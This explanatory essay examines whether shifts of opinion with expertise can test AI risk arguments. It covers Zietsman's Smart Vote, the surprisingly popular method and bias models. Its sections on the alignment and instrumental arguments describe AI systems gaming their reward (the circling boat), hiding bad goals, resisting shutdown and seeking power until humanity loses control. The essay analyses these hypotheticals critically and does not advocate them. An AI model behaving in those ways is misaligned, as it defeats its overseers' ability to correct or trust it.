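# Shifts of opinion with expertise as a test of AI risk arguments

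## The test and the arguments it is applied to

For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent researchers, think the danger is serious. Other researchers with similar training find the arguments for it weak. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to settle the dispute, and most people will never check every step of the arguments. Many outsiders therefore look for indirect signs of which side is right.

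People who use the expertise test judge an argument by how acceptance of it changes as listeners gain expertise in its subject. They count a rise in the argument's favour and a fall against it. Their reasoning is that knowledge helps people spot mistakes, so a bad argument should lose support among those who know more, and a good one should keep or gain it.

The test uses the trend with expertise, meaning the change in acceptance of an argument from less to more expert people. This trend can go against the majority opinion among experts. If 10 per cent of novices and 30 per cent of experts accept an argument, the trend favours it even though most experts reject it.

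Zietsman (2011), in *The Smart Vote Concept*, proposed an early version of the test that sorts people by intelligence instead of knowledge of the subject. For each possible answer to a question, Zietsman divided the percentage of the most intelligent group who chose it by the percentage of the least intelligent group who did, and selected the answer with the highest ratio. The trial run used five multiple-choice science questions from a survey of American adults. On one of them, 62.8 per cent of the high group and 14.5 per cent of the low group picked answer D, which was correct. Its ratio was 4.33, while no other answer had a ratio above 0.76. The method got all five questions right, whereas following the high group's most popular answers would have got four, and the average member of that group scored 42 per cent. So a shift in opinion between groups can point to the right answer even when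 the most popular answer is wrong. The demonstration is weaker than it looks, though, because people who write test questions tend to keep the ones that more able people answer correctly more often, as Zietsman partly concedes. Nobody has filtered arguments about the future of AI in that way.

### The alignment argument and the instrumental argument

Two arguments recur in studies of opinion on AI risk. Their wording here comes from Gates's (2022) interviews with researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

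According to the alignment argument, highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. In steps:

1. Designers must express what they want in a form that a machine can learn from, such as a score to maximise.
2. Human values are hard to write down, differ between people and change over time, so the score will leave out some of what the designers want.
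3. A system that is good at raising its score will do so even where the score and the designers' wishes come apart.
4. The more capable the system and the more it can do in the world, the more harm that gap can cause.

Gates illustrates the gap with a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to win the race but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle in one corner of the course, collecting bonuses as they reappeared, instead of racing.

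Critics mostly attack the move from a gap to a catastrophe. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to the fate of humanity, or so much weight to something else that humanity's fate hardly counts. Defenders can reply that the gap need not be large in every system. It is enough that designers cannot rule out a large gap before releasing a system, because a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

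According to the instrumental argument, highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people shutting them off or limiting them, and this is dangerous. "Instrumental" refers to things that are useful as means to some further goal. The steps are:

1. A highly intelligent system that acts in the world has some goal.
2. Almost whatever the goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and has plenty of resources. In Russell's example, a robot sent for coffee "can't fetch the coffee" if it is dead.
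3. The system therefore has a reason to resist people who try to switch it off or restrict it.
4. If it can outwit those people, they can no longer correct it.

Gates explains why this makes the alignment argument more serious. Engineers usually fix faulty machines by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt if a faulty system can prevent its own correction.

The standard reply is that something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because other things matter too, such as fairness and other people's welfare. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to that extreme.

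*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the instrumental argument with a mathematical model. In the model, an agent with randomly drawn goals chooses between options that open up different sets of possible futures. Under three of the four definitions of power tested, the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power. But no definition that supports this result can rank every pair of options. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants the power to prevent a few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants the power to bring about a few good ones, so the two may choose differently. The prediction is more useful for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, so the result supports one premise but does not settle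 the rest of the argument.

Both arguments also appear as parts of a longer one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid it out as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
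4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects.

The alignment argument bears mainly on the third claim and the instrumental argument on the fourth.

### Persuasiveness, belief and soundness

An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. If the conclusion is a probability, the premises must support it as strongly as the person making the argument claims. This matters for long arguments, because two people can both call every step "likely" and still disagree widely about the risk. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's six claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 26 per cent for the whole, while someone who gives each claim 60 per cent gets below 5 per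 cent.

An argument's persuasiveness is how far hearing it moves a listener towards its conclusion, so unlike soundness, it depends on the audience. Listeners' own opinions of an argument may be a poor guide to how far it moved them. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, the research group AI Impacts asked people for their probability of catastrophe before and after they read an argument. In the first round, many more people lowered their estimate than raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts attributes this to the counterarguments shown below the argument, since estimates rose overall in rounds without them.

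Belief in the conclusion is a separate matter, because people can reach it by other routes. AI Impacts has also published a list of ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and several have little to do with systems that resist control. One is that AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people. A biologist might study the instrumental argument closely and conclude that it fails, because designers will not build systems that care about staying switched on. She might still put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent, because she thinks it will help small groups to make new pathogens. In a survey that collected only that number, she would count as a worried expert, and a reader might take this as support for an argument she rejects. One reader who commented on the list was in a similar position. He or she was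 concerned about AI, but found that none of the ten arguments explained why very well.

Conversely, a researcher can, without contradiction, accept both the alignment argument and the instrumental argument and still think catastrophe very unlikely, because they think nobody will build a system intelligent enough for the arguments to matter. The expertise test therefore needs data on how people judge a particular argument, and estimates of overall risk are sometimes a poor substitute for that data.

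### Different people, or the same people later

Researchers can look for a trend by asking novices and experts the same question at one point in time and comparing their answers, or by asking the same people before and after they learn more.

Comparing different people takes little effort and can cover years of training, which no experiment could provide. But a gap between the groups does not necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 students accept an argument. If 15 of those 30 go on to specialise in the subject, but only 5 of the other 70 do, then 75 per cent of the specialists accept the argument even if no student changed their mind.

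Following the same people removes that explanation, at least for those who stay in the study. But news about AI may come out between the two interviews, and the people who agree to a second one may be those who liked the first. Participants also usually learn only a little. AI Impacts asked people for estimates before and after they read a single argument, so it measured the effect of reading a few lines. Ten years in the field may have a quite different effect.

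### Likelihood ratios and log-odds

The likelihood ratio determines how strongly a trend should change a listener's estimate that an argument is sound. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of sound arguments and 30 per cent of unsound ones gain acceptance with expertise. A rise in acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 60/30, or 2, in favour of soundness. A listener who gave the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound began at odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 2 gives 2 to 4, or a probability of 33 per cent. If unsound arguments gained acceptance as often as sound ones, the ratio would be 1, and the trend should not change the listener's estimate.

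Zietsman's 4.33 is a different quantity, which compares how often two groups chose an answer. The more often wrong answers produce a similar pattern, the weaker the pattern is as evidence that the answer is right.

Percentage points are a poor measure for comparing changes of mind that start from different probabilities. A listener who goes from 1 to 2 per cent has roughly doubled the odds, while one who goes from 50 to 51 per cent has hardly changed them. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p, capture this difference. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 per cent is a shift of 0.703 (from −4.595 to −3.892) and going from 50 to 51 per cent is a shift of 0.040, so the first change is almost eighteen times as large.

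On this scale, multiplying odds becomes addition. A likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69 whatever the listener's starting probability, and a ratio of 3 adds 1.10. Together they raise a probability of 10 per cent to 40 per cent. Adding them is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one piece to help predict the other. Arguments about AI often fail this condition. When a reader suggested voting on the ten arguments in terms of odds, the person running the poll for AI Impacts replied that the arguments' likelihood ratios were not independent in this way. Several of the ten describe the same route to catastrophe in different terms, so adding them up would count that route more than once.

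### What the test assumes

Getting from a trend to a verdict on an argument takes three premises, which later sections examine in turn.

The expertise must help people detect flaws in this particular argument. The objections above call for different skills. Noticing that "useful" does not imply "pursued at any cost" takes practice in analysing arguments but no knowledge of computing, whereas judging whether a modern AI system would take a badly worded instruction literally takes experience with such systems. Few people have both skills. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

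For the test to work, the difference in opinion must also come from that ability to find flaws. Zietsman raised the worry that, in the version of the test based on intelligence, clever people may share interests as well as insight. They might oppose welfare payments because they are more likely to fund them than to receive them. The remedy was to control for factors such as income and age, though Zietsman warned that interests can hide a real effect of intelligence as easily as they can imitate one. Interests are harder to control for with AI, because the expertise and the interest often come with the same job. People who build AI systems have careers that depend on the work going ahead, while people who study the dangers of AI may have chosen the subject because they were already worried.

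Finally, everyone must be judging the same argument. The short wording of the alignment argument makes this doubtful, because "fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended" covers both the boat going round in circles and the end of humanity. An engineer who has seen many small failures may think the claim is about those, and answer that they are real but not dangerous. A novice may picture a machine that turns on its makers, and agree that it would be dangerous. A survey would then show acceptance falling with expertise, even though the engineer has found no flaw in the argument the novice accepted.

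## When a trend with expertise is evidence

Zietsman calls the method of comparing high and low groups the Smart Vote. One example concerns sunk costs, which are money or effort that can't be recovered. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive is making a mistake, since the money is gone whether they stay or leave. Zietsman suggested that about 90 per cent of a weaker group and 70 per cent of a stronger group typically get problems of this kind wrong, so a majority vote fails in both. But the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 9 in the weaker group and 3 to 7 in the stronger one, almost four times as high. On the log-odds scale, support for the correct answer rises by 1.35, from −2.20 to −0.85.

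Those are round figures, and careful measurement gives the example less support. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many common thinking errors, including the sunk-cost error, had no correlation with cognitive ability. People who are good at checking their first impulse do seem to make the error less often, so the trend may depend on which ability a researcher measures. This is a problem for Zietsman's argument that if opinion does not differ by intelligence, no answer is more correct than the others. Staying to the end of the bad film is a mistake even if clever people do it as often as everyone else. A flat trend can mean that the ability measured does not help with the problem.

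When there are more than two possible answers, the verdict can also depend on how one measures the gain. Suppose two groups split between answers A, B and C as follows.

| Answer | Low group | High group | Difference in points | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | −20 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| B | 27% | 40% | +13 | 1.48 | +0.59 |
| C | 3% | 10% | +7 | 3.33 | +1.28 |

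B gains the most people, but C gains the most in proportion, so Zietsman's rule selects C. That is the right choice if ability multiplies a person's odds of picking a good answer. But ratios between small percentages are unstable. With 100 people in each group, C's ratio compares 3 people with 10, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 12. This matters less for the expertise test, where a listener usually either accepts an argument or rejects it. With only two answers, a gain for one is a loss for the other, so all three measures agree on the direction of the shift.

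### Trends that point to the wrong answer

Zietsman reports trying the method on many other tests and getting the right answer every time. Test questions are a favourable sample, though, and forecasts are a harder trial. In American survey data from 1984, the answers with the best ratios were that an all-out nuclear war before 1994 was highly unlikely and that a reduction in nuclear arms was moderately unlikely. On another question, the best-scoring answer was that the United States would not take part in a conventional war between 1976 and 1992. Zietsman counted all three as accurate, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles, and American troops fought a conventional war against Iraq in 1991. At least two of the forecasts look wrong, although someone who calls an event moderately unlikely has not necessarily judged badly if it happens.

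Psychologists have considered a similar inference for reasoning puzzles whose correct answer specialists dispute. Their version, the understanding/acceptance principle, holds that people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept the right rule for solving it. Hardman (2000), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that anyone could apply it successfully. One difficulty is that people can understand a rule and still not follow it. Hardman's example is a game in which players try to draw a red marble without looking. Many prefer a saucer with between five and nine red marbles in a hundred to a saucer with one red marble in ten, even though they admit that the second gives better odds.

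In a well-known puzzle about medical tests, the trend with ability leads toward the wrong answer. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or just under 2 per cent. Among university students who tried the puzzle, those who answered above 90 per cent had higher cognitive ability than those who answered below 10 per cent. Someone applying the Smart Vote to these students would have chosen the wrong answer. Perhaps the abler students focused sooner on the test's reliability, while some of the others reached a low number without calculating anything. Trained statisticians give the low answer, so the trend among people with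 moderate skill reverses at higher levels of skill.

*Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2000) argues that differences between people have no bearing on which rules of reasoning are correct, because those rules are "justified by analysis, not consensus". This is surely right about why 2 per cent is the correct answer. Anyone who can do the sum has no need to ask who agrees with it. But people use the expertise test when they cannot do the sum, or do not trust themselves to do it. For them, the trend is fallible evidence of what a good analysis would find.

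### What comparing groups removes

A small model helps to show when the trend is likely to mislead. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities for arguments about AI. Suppose that

log-odds of acceptance = c + βks

Here k is the listener's expertise, and s is +1 if the argument is sound and −1 if it is unsound. The positive number β measures how strongly expertise helps people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The term c covers everything that makes the argument easier or harder to accept for all listeners alike. For example, c would be negative for an argument that ends in human extinction, because such an argument sounds far-fetched to almost everyone.

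Set c at −2 and β at 0.5, and let k be 0 for novices and 1 for experts. About 12 per cent of novices accept the argument. Among experts, 18 per cent accept it if it is sound and 8 per cent if it is not. Most experts reject it either way, so their majority opinion is no help, and a listener who does not know c cannot tell whether 18 per cent is high or low. Subtracting the novices' log-odds from the experts' solves this:

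(c + βs) − c = βs

The result is +0.5 for a sound argument and −0.5 for an unsound one, whatever the value of c, so a trend can be informative when the size of the majority is not.

In this calculation, novices are useful because their answers reveal c. It does not matter whether novices are usually wrong, though people easily assume that they are. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, gave about 100 people history questions with two possible answers each, and showed them how somebody else had supposedly answered. Participants gave the same answer 8.07 times out of 10 when told that the person was an expert in history, but only 4.41 times out of 10 when told that the person was completely ignorant of history. Someone who knows nothing still has a 50 per cent chance of being right on a question with two options, so there is nothing to gain by choosing the opposite answer.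 In another of the experiments, participants expected an ignorant person to get 2.75 out of 10 such questions right, where guessing would give 5.

If half of a group of novices accept the instrumental argument because they are effectively guessing at random, their acceptance is not evidence against it. If 30 per cent of experts accept it, comparing them with those novices adds no evidence beyond the experts' own answers.

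However, a group can do worse than guessing. Zietsman's low group scored 15 per cent on the science questions, where guessing would have given 25 per cent, and its most popular answer to every question was wrong. Evidently these questions had wrong answers that appealed to people who knew little. The low group's choices showed which answers had this superficial appeal, so a researcher could discount its influence on the high group's choices too.

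Opposing the uninformed makes sense only on questions where something draws them towards the wrong answer in particular, so it should not be a general rule. Participants in a forum debate, *Aumann voting or how to vote when you're ignorant*, considered such a rule for people who have to vote on something they know nothing about. One of them objected that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A commenter doubted that, where opinion splits 95 to 5, the proportion of foolish supporters has much to do with which side is right. With AI risk, it is hard to know what draws uninformed people towards one answer or the other. Films about rebellious robots might make the instrumental argument seem familiar to one novice and too much like fiction to another.

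### A bias that changes with expertise

Comparing groups does not remove an influence that grows or shrinks with expertise. With a bias of this kind, the model becomes

log-odds of acceptance = c + βks + δk

and the trend from novices to experts is βs + δ. Keep β at 0.5 and suppose that δ is −0.8, perhaps because experts earn their living from AI and would rather not think it dangerous. Acceptance of a sound argument then changes by −0.3 and acceptance of an unsound one by −1.3. It falls in both cases, so a listener who looks only at the direction will reject a sound argument. A positive δ creates the opposite danger. It could arise if people who already accept an argument are more likely to take up the subject. The direction of the trend is reliable only if δ is smaller in size than β.

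Some biases cause a trend even when they are equally strong in experts and novices. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's existing opinion, has very little relation to intelligence. Because this bias pushes people towards whichever side they are already on, it would drive experts and novices apart if the two groups started on different sides. It would cancel, like c, if everyone had started with the same opinion.

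Listeners who knew δ could simply subtract it. Usually they do not know it, and the question is how much this ignorance should weaken the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks that the bias is as likely to favour the argument as to oppose it, and represents it by a bell curve with mean 0 and variance τ². A survey then finds a trend of d, with a standard error of e. If the argument is sound, d comes from a bell curve centred on β, and if it is unsound, from one centred on −β. In both cases the variance is τ² + e², because the unknown bias and the sampling error both spread the result out. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at d divided by the height of the second:

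exp(−(d − β)² / 2(τ² + e²)) ÷ exp(−(d + β)² / 2(τ² + e²)) = exp(2βd / (τ² + e²))

The terms in d² and β² are the same in both curves and cancel, which leaves the simple expression on the right.

Suppose β and d are both 0.5, so that the trend in the survey equals the one a sound argument would produce without any bias. Suppose also that e² is 0.05, roughly the value for a survey of 160 novices and 160 experts when about half of each group accept the argument. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for three values of τ and its effect on a listener who started at 20 per cent.

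| τ | Likelihood ratio, 160 people per group | Likelihood ratio, unlimited respondents | 20% becomes (160 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 22% |

When τ is 0.5, biases are typically about as large as the effect of insight, and the trend is still respectable evidence, but when τ is 1 the trend is weak evidence. Surveying more people hardly helps, because a larger sample reduces e but not τ. Even a survey of every machine learning researcher in the world, which would measure the trend among them almost perfectly, would not show how much of the trend came from their interests.

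Surveying a different kind of expert can add evidence that surveying more of the same kind cannot. Suppose two groups of experts have independent biases, and each group shows a trend with a likelihood ratio of 5.3. The combined ratio is 5.3 × 5.3, or about 28, whereas repeating the survey in the first group would never raise the ratio above 7.4. The gain will usually be smaller in practice, because real groups of experts read the same news and sometimes work for the same companies, so their biases are seldom fully independent.

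The listener may also have a view about which way the bias goes. If she expects career interests to lower the experts' acceptance by 0.5, she should add 0.5 to the observed trend before putting it in the formula. A flat trend then supports the argument as much as a rise of 0.5 would have without the correction, and a fall of 0.5 counts neither for nor against it. Two people can therefore agree on every number in a survey and reasonably draw opposite conclusions from it because they disagree about what experts stand to gain.

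The formula also depends on β, the amount that expertise helps. If β is only 0.1, a trend of 0.5 with τ at 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 instead of 5.3. Treating a large shift in opinion as strong evidence would be odd when the people who shifted have little relevant skill. The formula can overstate the evidence from very large trends because it takes τ as known. With β and τ both at 0.5, the sunk-cost trend of 1.35 would have a likelihood ratio of 90, and hardly anyone should be that confident. In practice a listener is unsure of τ, and a surprisingly large trend is a reason to suspect a larger bias than she had allowed for.

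### Test questions and the "enlightened public"

Examiners have long checked their questions by looking at how answers vary with ability. They calculate a question's discrimination, most simply as the share of high scorers who answer it correctly minus the share of low scorers who do. For the question from Zietsman's trial whose correct answer was D, the discrimination was 0.48. A figure near zero means the question does little to separate strong candidates from weak ones. A negative figure means the strong candidates do worse, often because the examiner has marked the wrong option as correct.

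That last use is close to the expertise test, since the examiner infers from a trend that an answer is wrong. It works well because examiners have advantages that people studying AI risk lack. Examiners can tell which candidates are able from their scores on dozens of other questions with known answers. Candidates also have no stake in whether the answer to question 12 is B or D, so τ is small. Nobody can grade AI researchers on dozens of earlier arguments about superhuman machines, and many of these researchers have a large stake in the answer.

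Another approach is to measure the sources of bias and remove them statistically. The economist Bryan Caplan did this in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), using a survey that asked economists and the general public the same questions about the economy. Caplan estimated how answers varied with economic training and with traits such as income and political ideology. Caplan then calculated what members of the public would believe if they kept their incomes and politics but had the training of an economist, and called the result the beliefs of the "enlightened public". Where those beliefs stay close to the economists' beliefs, differences in income or ideology cannot explain why economists disagree with the public.

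In *Intelligent Thinking About Abortion*, Zietsman found that Americans with IQs above 120 were 87 per cent more likely than those with IQs below 85 to support legal abortion for any reason. The link remained after similar controls for education, income, age, social class, political ideology and belief in God. Zietsman concluded that legal abortion was the smarter policy. That conclusion goes too far, because people who agree on every fact about abortion can still disagree about the value of a foetus's life, and no one has shown that people who score high on intelligence tests are better judges of that value. The controls also leave out any influence that nobody measured.

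Caplan's calculation compares people who differ in training but have similar incomes and politics, and such people are easy to find. In AI, expertise and a vested interest often come with the same job, so the nearest equivalents are retired researchers and academics in neighbouring fields.

A poor choice of controls can also hide a real trend. Suppose studying the instrumental argument makes people more worried about technology in general. A researcher who controls for that worry will remove part of the effect of understanding the argument, and may report no trend.

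### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Besides looking at novices' answers, we can estimate how popular an answer would have been anyway by asking people to predict how others will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask respondents for this prediction as well as their own answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than respondents predicted.

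Their standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The correct answer is "no", and most people who give it probably know the capital is Harrisburg. They also realise that many others will get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority. People who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction of the "yes" vote is therefore higher than the actual vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

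Prelec and colleagues also show why it is not enough to ask people how confident they are. In a pair of made-up questions, two thirds of respondents answer yes to each. On both questions the yes voters are 67 per cent confident and the no voters are 83 per cent confident, yet the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. What differs is how people would vote if things were otherwise:

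- On the first question, about 95 per cent would vote yes if yes were correct, and 67 per cent if it were not.
- On the second, 67 per cent would vote yes if yes were correct, and 17 per cent if it were not.

Respondents know these figures but do not know which answer is correct, so their predictions fall between the two. The average predicted vote for yes works out to 81 per cent on the first question and 42 per cent on the second. The actual vote for yes is 67 per cent on both, which is lower than predicted on the first question and higher than predicted on the second, so the method correctly picks no for the first and yes for the second.

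The surprisingly popular method also did well with real respondents. Over 490 yes-or-no items, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement was 48 per cent on questions about state capitals but only 14 per cent on a set of general knowledge questions. In one study, art professionals judged whether modern artworks had a market price above $30,000. Most such works are cheaper than that, so the professionals leaned towards the low answer even for expensive ones. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of judging correctly, while a majority vote of the panel had only a 10 per cent chance. Each professional had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and majority voting counted that allowance once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by accepting the high answer when about a quarter of the panel chose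 it.

Something similar could be happening with AI risk. Researchers know that most predictions of disaster have been wrong, and they may each allow for this when judging the instrumental argument. If so, most researchers could reject the argument even though many had found no particular fault in it. A survey could ask researchers whether they accept the argument and what share of their colleagues they think accept it. If 30 per cent accepted it and the average prediction was 15 per cent, acceptance would be surprisingly popular.

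Reading much into that result would be risky. The proof that the method works assumes that respondents know roughly how the vote would split if each answer were correct. People have some sense of this for state capitals, but it is much harder to say how many AI researchers would accept the instrumental argument if it were sound, and how many if it were not. Researchers may also keep quiet about their worries for fear of looking foolish. Their colleagues would then underestimate how common the worries were, and acceptance would seem surprisingly popular even if nobody had special knowledge. And as Prelec and colleagues point out, the method can do no better than the evidence available to respondents, so if that evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best will be too.

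*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to questions that ask people to rank several options. A direct extension would need predictions about every possible ranking, which soon becomes impractical as options are added. The ten arguments AI Impacts lists, for instance, could be ranked by strength in more than 3.6 million ways. The paper's solution is to have each respondent predict only which option others will put first, or a single ranking.

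### Finding people who are right when most are wrong

All these methods need some way to tell who knows more, or to get useful predictions from everyone. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first writers to argue at length that AI could destroy humanity, suggested identifying reliable people by their record of disagreeing correctly. A pollster would give ten thousand educated people a long list of disputed questions, including a few whose answers the pollster is sure about, and then see what else the people who get those few right tend to believe. In a simpler version, the pollster asks a thousand economists whether the economy will recover, and also whether they have a strong opinion on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the economists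 who firmly accept many-worlds make different forecasts from the rest, Yudkowsky would pay attention to the difference.

The obvious weakness is the choice of "settled" questions. Yudkowsky regards many-worlds as clearly correct, but plenty of physicists do not, and a wrong answer key would pick out the wrong people. One reader objected that someone who cannot follow the mathematics should give considerable weight to the physicists who disagree. Yudkowsky replied that respondents may reach the right answer however they like, including by choosing the right physicists to trust, but conceded that the answers in the key must be true. He also acknowledges that the answers he feels surest of are all about abstract, rather philosophical subjects, and have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition. Adding questions from other fields would make the test broader, but would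 also make an error in the key more likely.

The method works only if people who are right about one disputed subject also tend to be right about others. Some call this tendency a general factor of correctness. It is hard to detect by counting correct answers to settled questions, because the best scores will go to people who always agree with the experts, and they may be unable to judge questions on which the experts disagree. A pollster would therefore have to score only the cases in which people depart from expert opinion.

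Even then, a correlation might come entirely from the people who are wrong most often. People who believe in both astrology and Bigfoot are probably wrong about many other things. That alone would make correct answers correlate across subjects, even if nobody were unusually good at being right. To show that some people are, a poll would have to find the same pattern among people who make few obvious mistakes.

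People can also hold a true belief for a bad reason. Yudkowsky's example is someone who accepts many-worlds because a world where Jesus is Batman would be fun, and who may well believe in homeopathy too. A reader added that publishing the answer key would weaken the test, because people who wanted to seem rational could learn which answers to give.

Copying is a more serious problem for AI risk. People who are right about five unpopular ideas look impressive, but less so if they all got the ideas from the same person, who may have been lucky. Yudkowsky has many readers and has argued both for many-worlds and for the view that AI is extremely dangerous. Suppose some of those readers adopted both opinions from the same essays. A poll that treated many-worlds as settled would then count them as reliable dissenters who are unusually worried about AI, even if none of them had examined the alignment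 argument or the instrumental argument for themselves. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that "meta should be spice, not meat", and did not intend such methods to replace examining the arguments.

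## Which kinds of expertise bear on AI risk

How much we can learn from a shift of opinion with expertise depends on β, the extent to which expertise helps people tell sound arguments from unsound ones. For arguments about AI risk, β will differ between kinds of expertise. Technical AI knowledge is skill in building and studying machine learning systems. Argument familiarity is knowledge of the published arguments about AI risk and replies to them. Forecasting skill is a measured record of accurate probability estimates. People can have one of these without the other two, and each helps them assess different steps of the alignment argument and the instrumental argument.

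### Technical AI knowledge

People who train machine learning systems are well placed to judge the parts of the alignment argument about training. An experienced researcher has probably seen systems raise their scores in ways their designers did not want, and knows which remedies work on current systems. This experience also bears on the first step of the instrumental argument, that a highly intelligent system will have some goal, because whether a trained system has anything stable enough to call a goal depends partly on how it was trained.

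Technical AI knowledge is less useful for judging whether human values are too complicated to write down, a problem that lawyers and moral philosophers have worked on for far longer than engineers. Technical knowledge also gives little insight into whether a system with a goal has a reason to stay switched on. Tarsney could study a question of that kind with a mathematical model of choice, without training any system.

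Leading researchers' arguments often combine engineering with other subjects. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes an argument by Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. LeCun argues that evolution gave people a drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to give machines the same drive. He adds that to build a robot that would destroy everything in its path to fetch coffee, engineers would have to be extremely talented but careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards. His experience counts for a good deal on how easy safeguards are to add, but for less on whether machines would have the drive only if engineers built it in. According to the instrumental argument, the drive would arise anyway, as a means to whatever goal the system had.

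Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have had careers much like LeCun's but think the danger is serious, so even the highest level of technical AI knowledge does not settle how serious it is. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* considers how much weight the three men's views deserve. They were right to back neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write out rules and logic. But their main reason was that neural networks resemble the brain, which is probably not why the networks succeeded, and they did not foresee how fast AI would advance in recent years. The essay recommends giving their views more weight than most other sources, but less than leading experts in other fields would get, because there are "no real experts" on the course of AI progress.

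*Against Conflating Expertise* compares AI developers to a master mechanic of printing presses in Gutenberg's time, who would not have been the best person to predict how printing would change the world. The comparison works well for AI's effects on politics or employment. But the mechanic would have been the right person to ask whether the press could injure someone, so the comparison works less well for the alignment argument, which is partly about how the AI itself will behave.

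### Argument familiarity

Someone who knows the literature can tell which version of an argument is under discussion and whether anyone has answered a given objection. Yampolskiy complains that many commentators have read none of the main books on AI risk, or have dismissed the whole case after meeting a weak version of it. Many specialists do not know the literature well either. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63 per cent of the AI experts surveyed had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the term for the idea behind the instrumental argument.

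Familiarity with the arguments helps most in judging the reasoning that connects their steps. A reader who knows the debate will notice the move from "power is useful for almost any goal" to "the system will seek power at any cost", because critics have been pointing it out for years. Familiarity helps less with factual claims. Newcomers often object that people could simply turn a misbehaving system off. The standard answer is that a system able to outwit people would see this coming, and Yampolskiy adds that people cannot simply turn off computer viruses, which are far less capable. But virus writers make viruses small and design them to spread, whereas a large AI model needs specialised hardware. How easily such a model could copy itself to machines outside its developers' control is a question for security engineers, and someone who knows the standard answer well may still be unable to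 tell whether it is right.

### Forecasting skill

Good forecasters know how often predicted disasters happen and how long new technologies take to spread, and they are practiced at turning a series of "likely" steps into a single probability. This helps in assessing a long argument such as Carlsmith's, especially its early claims that powerful goal-directed systems will become affordable and that people will have strong incentives to build them. It is little help in deciding whether having a goal implies having a reason to resist shutdown.

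The best forecasters have a mixed record on AI itself. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, including specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

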